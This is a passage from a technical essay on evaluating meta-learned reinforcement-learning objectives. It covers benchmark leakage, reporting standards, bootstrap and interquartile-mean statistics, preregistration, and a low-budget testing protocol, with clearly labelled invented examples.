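The Atari and MinAtar figures assume unlimited training runs in each game. They also treat the games as independent samples of the intended range of environments, which favours both suites. If 57 Atari games contain less variety than 57 environments from different sources, the true error for a general claim is larger.

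Many image classifiers make mostly the same mistakes, which may also protect a benchmark when it is reused. This similarity probably helps with losses that stay close to PPO. It helps less when researchers compare very different rules, such as PPO, DiscoRL and the planning rules of Sygkounas and colleagues. It also doesn't remove an accidental fit to the benchmark that all descendants of the same algorithm share.

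Benchmarks also differ in how much feedback they give. A Kaggle participant receives a score but cannot see the hidden answers. Researchers can inspect ImageNet's test images and labels, so secrecy cannot explain why its rankings held up. A designer can learn even more from simulated environments by running them without limit, changing one quantity at a time and seeing exactly how an objective responds. Papers often publish results for every environment, as Oh and colleagues did with learning curves for all 57 Atari games, so a later designer can work on the games where a rule failed.

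Researchers may use this freedom only modestly. A design change that has a plausible reason and helps in many games is less likely to be an accident than one found by blind search. The image and Kaggle results suggest that ordinary research practice can be surprisingly safe, but they come from much larger test sets. The automated searches described earlier can also exploit small differences more persistently than people usually do. The evidence therefore supports using old environments for rough comparisons, but not trusting a lead of a few points over four games.

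### What the proposed remedies leave open

Earlier papers cannot have tuned directly to a new environment. But some environments with new names reproduce older tasks. Craftax-Classic, one of OPEN's tests, is a faster version of Crafter, which dates from 2021, and Brax's Ant reproduces an older robot task. Even when the task is new, it begins to influence later designs once researchers publish results on it. An environment's designers may also choose tasks that standard algorithms can already learn, which would favour objectives similar to the ones those algorithms use.

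A private test server, such as the planned private version of DiscoBench, can hide the environments from both researchers and language models. If its datasets are available elsewhere, a model may still have read about them, and only their role in the test will be secret. Newly collected data would offer better protection. Each score also leaks some information about the test environments, so the server should limit submissions or use a method such as the reusable holdout. Compute already limits submissions of training objectives, because a test with 20 environments and five seeds requires 100 complete training runs per submission.

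Keeping the test environments secret on a private server does not prevent warm starts. An objective based on PPO can still benefit from PPO's long history on similar tasks. The server should therefore also run the algorithm the objective was based on, with the same tuning rule.

Procedural generation can produce far more tests than people could write by hand, but the number of tasks can overstate their variety. DiscoGen's tasks, about 99.3 billion in total, recombine at most 97 datasets and environments across all 14 areas, so an agent may get a new task and have already seen every environment in it. The tasks are also unevenly distributed, with 98% in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues recommend giving each area equal weight when sampling, which corrects this imbalance but adds no new data.

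Retiring a used benchmark mainly means relabelling it. Once Atari has been used to discover a rule, researchers can keep using it to develop that rule and its descendants, but should stop calling it a held-out test for them. Relabelling does not remove Atari's influence from existing algorithms or from language models' training data. It also makes comparison with older papers harder, so researchers may want to keep reporting the old scores separately.

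Testing an old discovery in an environment built later gives stronger protection against leakage. The original LPG dates from 2020, before Crafter existed, so testing its original weights on Crafter would avoid any leakage from Crafter into the rule. But Oh and colleagues choose the learning rate and one other setting by hand in new environments, so the test also needs a fixed tuning procedure. Repeating LPG's search today would not give the same protection, because later results could influence the researchers' choices. Researchers also mostly retest rules that became well known, so the results may not represent discoveries in general.

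### A direct measurement of leakage

The most convincing study would assign environments to public and sealed sets at random before anyone used them. Researchers would then work normally with the public set for a few years. At the end, an independent group would train agents with the resulting objectives in both sets, using fresh seeds and the same tuning rule. It would also test an old objective that someone had frozen before the environments existed. If $A$ is the advantage over a tuned baseline, the estimated leakage is

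$$L = (A_{\text{public}} - A_{\text{sealed}})_{\text{new}} - (A_{\text{public}} - A_{\text{sealed}})_{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose the new objective leads by 0.12 on the public set and 0.05 on the sealed set, while the old one leads by 0.04 and 0.03. The estimated leakage is then 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06. Subtracting the old objective's difference corrects for a public set on which improvements are easier to achieve.

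The study would need many environments. If each objective's advantage varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the two objectives vary independently, 15 environments in each set give a standard error of 0.052. An estimate of 0.06 would be barely larger than its standard error. About 45 environments in each set would reduce the standard error to 0.03. Testing several new objectives would help less than adding environments, because every objective would be tested on the same split, with the same accidental features.

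This design measures leakage from all sources together, so identifying the causes would take separate experiments. To measure the effect of a warm start, researchers could run the same search from PPO and from an algorithm with no history on the public set, then compare how much each search improves on its starting point in both sets. To measure what a language model has memorised, they could give it the same environment twice, once under its usual name and once with new names and the observations in a different order. Reordering the inputs makes no difference on average to a fully connected network that starts from random weights, so both versions are equally difficult for the agent. The researchers should also ask the model to identify the renamed version, because the number of observations and actions may be enough to recognise it.

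## What an honest report contains

Readers can judge how much of a discovered objective's lead comes from selection, unequal tuning or benchmark reuse only if its designers disclose how they found and tested it. Related fields already have checklists. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, list 14 practices for automated searches for a network structure rather than a loss. These include releasing code, repeating the search with several seeds and comparing it with random search. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a checklist for experiments that begins with the claim under test. The book also warns against single seeds, weak baselines and using the final test scenarios during tuning.

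Discovered objectives need most of these checks and a few more. For example, none of Lindauer and Hutter's 14 practices requires researchers to report how many candidates the search scored or how often they looked at test results.

### The reporting standard

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Intended environments, learners and horizons | They determine which failures count as meta-overfitting |
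| The role of every environment, including its role in earlier work the design builds on | A score from a discovery environment is not evidence of transfer |
| Candidate count across all searches, and which searches built on which | The winner's score contains more luck if the search tried more candidates |
| How often anyone saw meta-test results, and what changed afterwards | A change made after a look turns the test into validation |
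| Tuning ranges, trials and compute for the objective and the baseline | Tuning alone can produce a lead |
| Failed runs and their causes | Leaving out crashes makes a fragile objective look reliable |
| Scores for every environment and every run | An average can hide a complete failure |
| Each change of learner or horizon, tested separately | Otherwise nobody can tell what caused a loss of advantage |
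| The frozen objective, training code and prompts | Other researchers need the same objective to repeat the test |

A report must describe its tuning budget specifically. Lindauer and Hutter object to phrases such as "We slightly tuned the hyperparameters" because nobody can reproduce what they describe. A more useful description would be "20 learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01, with two seeds each, for both the loss and PPO." The report must be just as specific about the compute time spent on discovery. If a team runs $k$ searches in parallel, checks each winner and keeps the best, Lindauer and Hutter count the total compute time as $k(T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{valid}})$, where $T_{\text{search}}$ is the time for one search and $T_{\text{valid}}$ is the time for one check.

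Designers should also specify when in training they measured the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated several algorithms on 26 Atari games. CURL had appeared better than an older algorithm, DER, but each of its published scores was a maximum over evaluations. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

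An honest report includes the scores of individual runs, since the random seeds alone may not reproduce them. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because computations on graphics processors are not fully repeatable. With the individual scores, other researchers can at least recompute the averages and intervals.

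The code release should include the whole training program. Lindauer and Hutter cite an image-classification experiment in which better training techniques improved accuracy by 3%, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1%. A loss published without its training code might also leave out most of what produced the score. Lindauer and Hutter recommend releasing the code as it ran, since researchers who plan to clean it up first often never release it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that some bugs can be mistaken for findings, such as a discount applied per episode instead of per step, and recommends unit tests as part of the evaluation. A search can adapt a loss to such a bug, and the loss may then stop working in correct code.

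The release should include the prompts, because they may reveal the test environments to a language model. Gallego recommends checking them for such leaks and reporting the cause of every failed transfer along with the failure rate.

### Repeating the runs and repeating the search

Results vary both between runs with the same objective and between searches, which may find different objectives. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the lead over the baseline that run $j$ measures for the objective from search $i$:

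$$Y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average lead of the objectives this search method finds, $u_i$ is how far objective $i$ lies above or below that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of a single run. With $S$ searches and $R$ runs for each resulting objective, the standard error of the average lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SR}},$$

where $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $u_i$ and $e_{ij}$.

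The table compares the design that MetaGenRL's designers used (six searches, two runs each) with that of Goldie and colleagues in 2025 (one search, 16 runs), for the invented values $\sigma_u = 0.05$ and $\sigma_e = 0.10$:

| Design | Standard error for one objective | Standard error for the search method |
|---|---|---|
| Six searches, two runs each | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| One search, 16 runs | 0.025 | 0.056 |

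The better design depends on the claim. One search is enough for someone who wants to use the released weights of a particular rule, because they only need an accurate measurement of that rule. But someone who wants to run the search on their own tasks needs to know how good its results usually are. Goldie and colleagues wanted to compare search methods, so the second column matters for their main question. In this example, their intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be for that question, and correcting them would require more searches. However, they did not tune the settings of their searches, which avoids one source of unreported attempts.

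MetaGenRL's 12 runs are not independent, because the two runs from each search share an objective. Treating them as independent would make the standard error about 10% too small in the example. It is safer to average each pair and calculate the standard error from the six averages.

The MetaGenRL paper also plots its best objective on LunarLander separately, and this objective did better and varied less than the average over all searches. Getting a result like that requires running several searches and choosing among them, so a report should give the total compute for all the searches next to the score.

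Comparisons between search methods can use the same principle. Oved and colleagues drew 2,000 random resamples of whole searches and recorded how often the methods' ranking changed. They also recommend reporting the best score for different numbers and lengths of searches, which requires no new runs because the logs already contain the data.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Designers usually summarise runs from several environments in one number. A mean can depend mostly on one environment with very high scores. The median of the environments' average scores avoids this but needs many runs to be reliable. Agarwal and colleagues found that it took 50 to 100 runs per game on the 26 Atari games, whereas most papers use three to ten.

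"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the median. It pools the scores of runs from all environments, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the invented scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 4.0, the ordinary mean is 1.0 and the interquartile mean is 0.65. On the Atari games, the interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals than the median.

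A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of this summary:

1. In each environment, draw as many runs as there are, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the resampled runs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare an objective with a baseline, one resamples both and calculates the difference each time. The difference can be clear even when their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of DER per game. With ten or more runs, the intervals contained the right value about as often as they should, but with three runs they were too narrow.

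In transfer tests, the interquartile mean can hide complete failure on a task. Suppose an objective scores 0.80 in every run on three games and 0 in every run on a fourth. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the runs, which is exactly the failed game, so it is still 0.80, while the ordinary mean is 0.60. Meta-test sets are usually small enough for a full table of scores, and Goldie and colleagues publish the unaggregated returns in a supplement. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such tables become overwhelming with many tasks, and recommend plotting the share of runs above each score.

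The stratified bootstrap also keeps the environments fixed, so it estimates how the result would vary with new runs in the same games and leaves out the variation between games. Suppose a loss's score minus the baseline's is −0.10, −0.04, −0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.11 in six games, an average of 0.01. If the loss and the baseline each have 16 runs per game, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, an interval for the mean that reflects only the variation between runs goes from about −0.02 to 0.04. An interval that treats the games as a sample of possible games goes from −0.07 to 0.09.

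One can also resample the environments, but six are too few for this to work well. It is simpler to calculate one lead per environment and use a t-interval, which allows for the small sample, as in the second interval above. If several environments come from one suite, their leads probably resemble each other, so the suites should be the units. The t-interval still assumes that the test environments are a fair sample of those the objective is intended for, which is rarely true of a standard benchmark.

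### An invented report

The following example is invented. Loss K replaces PPO's policy loss, and its designers intend it for simulated robots and games. They searched on six robots, used two others for meta-validation, and tested on six new robots from the same simulator (near) and six games from six different suites (far). They scored 680 losses across two searches, one of which they abandoned. They looked at the meta-test results once.

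Loss K and PPO each received 60 tuning trials on the discovery robots, by which point PPO had stopped improving. Each then kept one configuration for all tests. Seven of 2,304 evaluation runs diverged, five of them with Loss K, and the designers gave these runs the score of an untrained agent. The table shows Loss K's mean lead over PPO on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% intervals and 16 fresh seeds per environment:

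| Network and training steps | Discovery robots | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2.5 million | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) |
| Small, 10 million (as in the search) | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) |
| Small, 40 million | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Large, 10 million | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |

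The intervals for the discovery robots reflect only variation between runs, while the others also include variation between environments. In the second row, the individual leads were 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 on the near test, and the six leads from the previous example on the far test. The meta-generalisation gap was 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) for the near test and 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) for the far. Loss K's lead on the discovery robots shrank between 10 million and 40 million steps because PPO caught up, rising from 0.70 to 0.78 while Loss K rose from 0.80 to 0.82.

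These results support this claim: "On new robots in this simulator, Loss K trained small networks to scores 0.07 higher than tuned PPO did after 10 million steps (95% interval 0.03 to 0.11)."

The results don't support the claim that Loss K is a better general-purpose loss than PPO. On the games, Loss K could be considerably better or worse. Because the designers had included games in the intended use, the far gap is evidence of meta-overfitting. The table also has no result for the large network at 40 million steps, and it can't show how often another search would find a loss as good as this one.

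### Wording limited claims

Many teams won't be able to follow the whole protocol, but their results can still be useful if their report accurately describes what they did. The examples below are also invented.

| Situation | Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The designers used the meta-test twice | "Loss K leads PPO by 0.05 on held-out games." | "Loss K trailed PPO by 0.02 on these games. After a change to the loss, it led by 0.05. No unused test games remain." |
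| Nobody retuned the baseline | "Loss K outperforms PPO." | "Loss K outperforms PPO at its published settings. Tuning PPO might remove the lead." |
| The team could afford only one search | "The method discovers losses that outperform PPO." | "One search found a loss that outperforms PPO. It is unknown how often another search would." |
| The gap's interval includes zero | "Loss K does not overfit." | "The gap was 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07), so Loss K may have kept its whole lead or lost most of it." |

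It is especially easy to mistake a non-significant difference for proof that there is no difference, which is partly why Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests. A small or noisy experiment will often produce an interval that includes zero, so readers who make this mistake would be most reassured by the weakest tests.

Designers who want to show that a gap is small should choose a limit in advance. If the limit is 0.05, the whole interval has to lie below it. Loss K's near test doesn't meet this standard, because its interval reaches 0.07. If the estimate stayed at 0.03, the designers would need roughly five times as much data to bring the whole interval below 0.05.

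### Preregistration

Preregistration, which is common in clinical trials, means publishing the plan of a study before seeing the results. For a discovered objective, it makes sense to do this in two steps. Before the search, the designers record the intended use and the role of each environment. Before the meta-test, they record the frozen objective, the tuning rule, the number of seeds, the treatment of crashed runs and the main comparison. If they don't want to reveal the objective yet, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

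Naming the main comparison in advance is particularly important. The table for Loss K has 12 intervals. If they were independent, the chance that at least one misses the true value would be about 46%. Designers who pick the most impressive cell afterwards will often pick a chance result. The report should still include the other cells as secondary results.

A fixed plan only has to bind the final test, so researchers can still explore and follow up on surprises before then. During that stage they can change prompts, search spaces and algorithms freely, provided they count the candidates. They can also depart from the plan later if they report the change and the reason.

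Preregistration is harder to enforce here than in medicine because anyone can run a public simulator privately, see the results and then register a plan that fits them. Independent testers or a private test server would give better protection.

### A protocol for small budgets

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, note that experiments have grown along with the available compute, often at the expense of statistical evidence. The cost of careful testing is small compared with that of a typical search, however. Take a search the size of one by Sygkounas and colleagues, with 240 candidates, five environments and 6,000 training runs. The checks below are in the order in which a team with little compute should do them:

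| Check | Training runs | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish environment roles, candidate count, logs and code | 0 | Readers can estimate selection effects and reuse the data |
| Tune the baseline with 20 settings in the five discovery environments | 100 | Shows whether better settings would remove the lead |
| Test both sides in eight new environments, three seeds each | 48 | Shows whether the lead transfers |
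| Retrain both sides in the discovery environments, five fresh seeds each | 50 | Removes lucky seeds and provides the gap |
| Repeat with a larger network, two seeds per environment | 20 | Reveals strong dependence on the learner |
| Repeat with four times the horizon, two seeds per environment | Equivalent to 80 | Reveals late collapse or a baseline that catches up |
| Repeat the whole search | 6,000 | Begins to show how reliable the search method is |

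Baseline tuning comes before the transfer test because a lead over a poorly tuned baseline can transfer perfectly and still be weak evidence that the discovered objective is better. New environments come before fresh seeds because, as in the theory section's example, accidental fit to the environments can inflate the score much more than lucky seeds can. A team whose users will train for much longer than the search did should test a longer training horizon before the larger network.

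Reading the winning code also requires no training runs. Gallego recommends a text search for conditions that test for particular settings, though this would miss failures such as the kernel that ran out of fast memory.

A small transfer test can detect only large effects. If leads vary between environments with a standard deviation of 0.10, and single runs vary by the same amount, a test with eight environments and three seeds in each has a 95% interval of about ±0.11. Using 24 environments with one seed each, for the same total of 48 runs, would narrow the interval to about ±0.07.

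Excluding the repeated search, the checks take about 300 runs in total, or 5% of the compute used for discovery. The team could free up that compute by scoring 12 fewer candidates. If the candidates were independent draws, this would reduce the winner's expected lead over the average candidate by less than 1%.

A team that doesn't have the compute for a second full search could run two searches of half the length. If candidates were independent, the best from both would be as good on average as the best from one long search. An evolutionary search builds on earlier candidates, so its best result may be worse when the search is split. Two searches give only a rough idea of how reliable the method is, but if one finds a loss function with a lead of 0.10 and the other finds no improvement, anyone planning to use the method should know.
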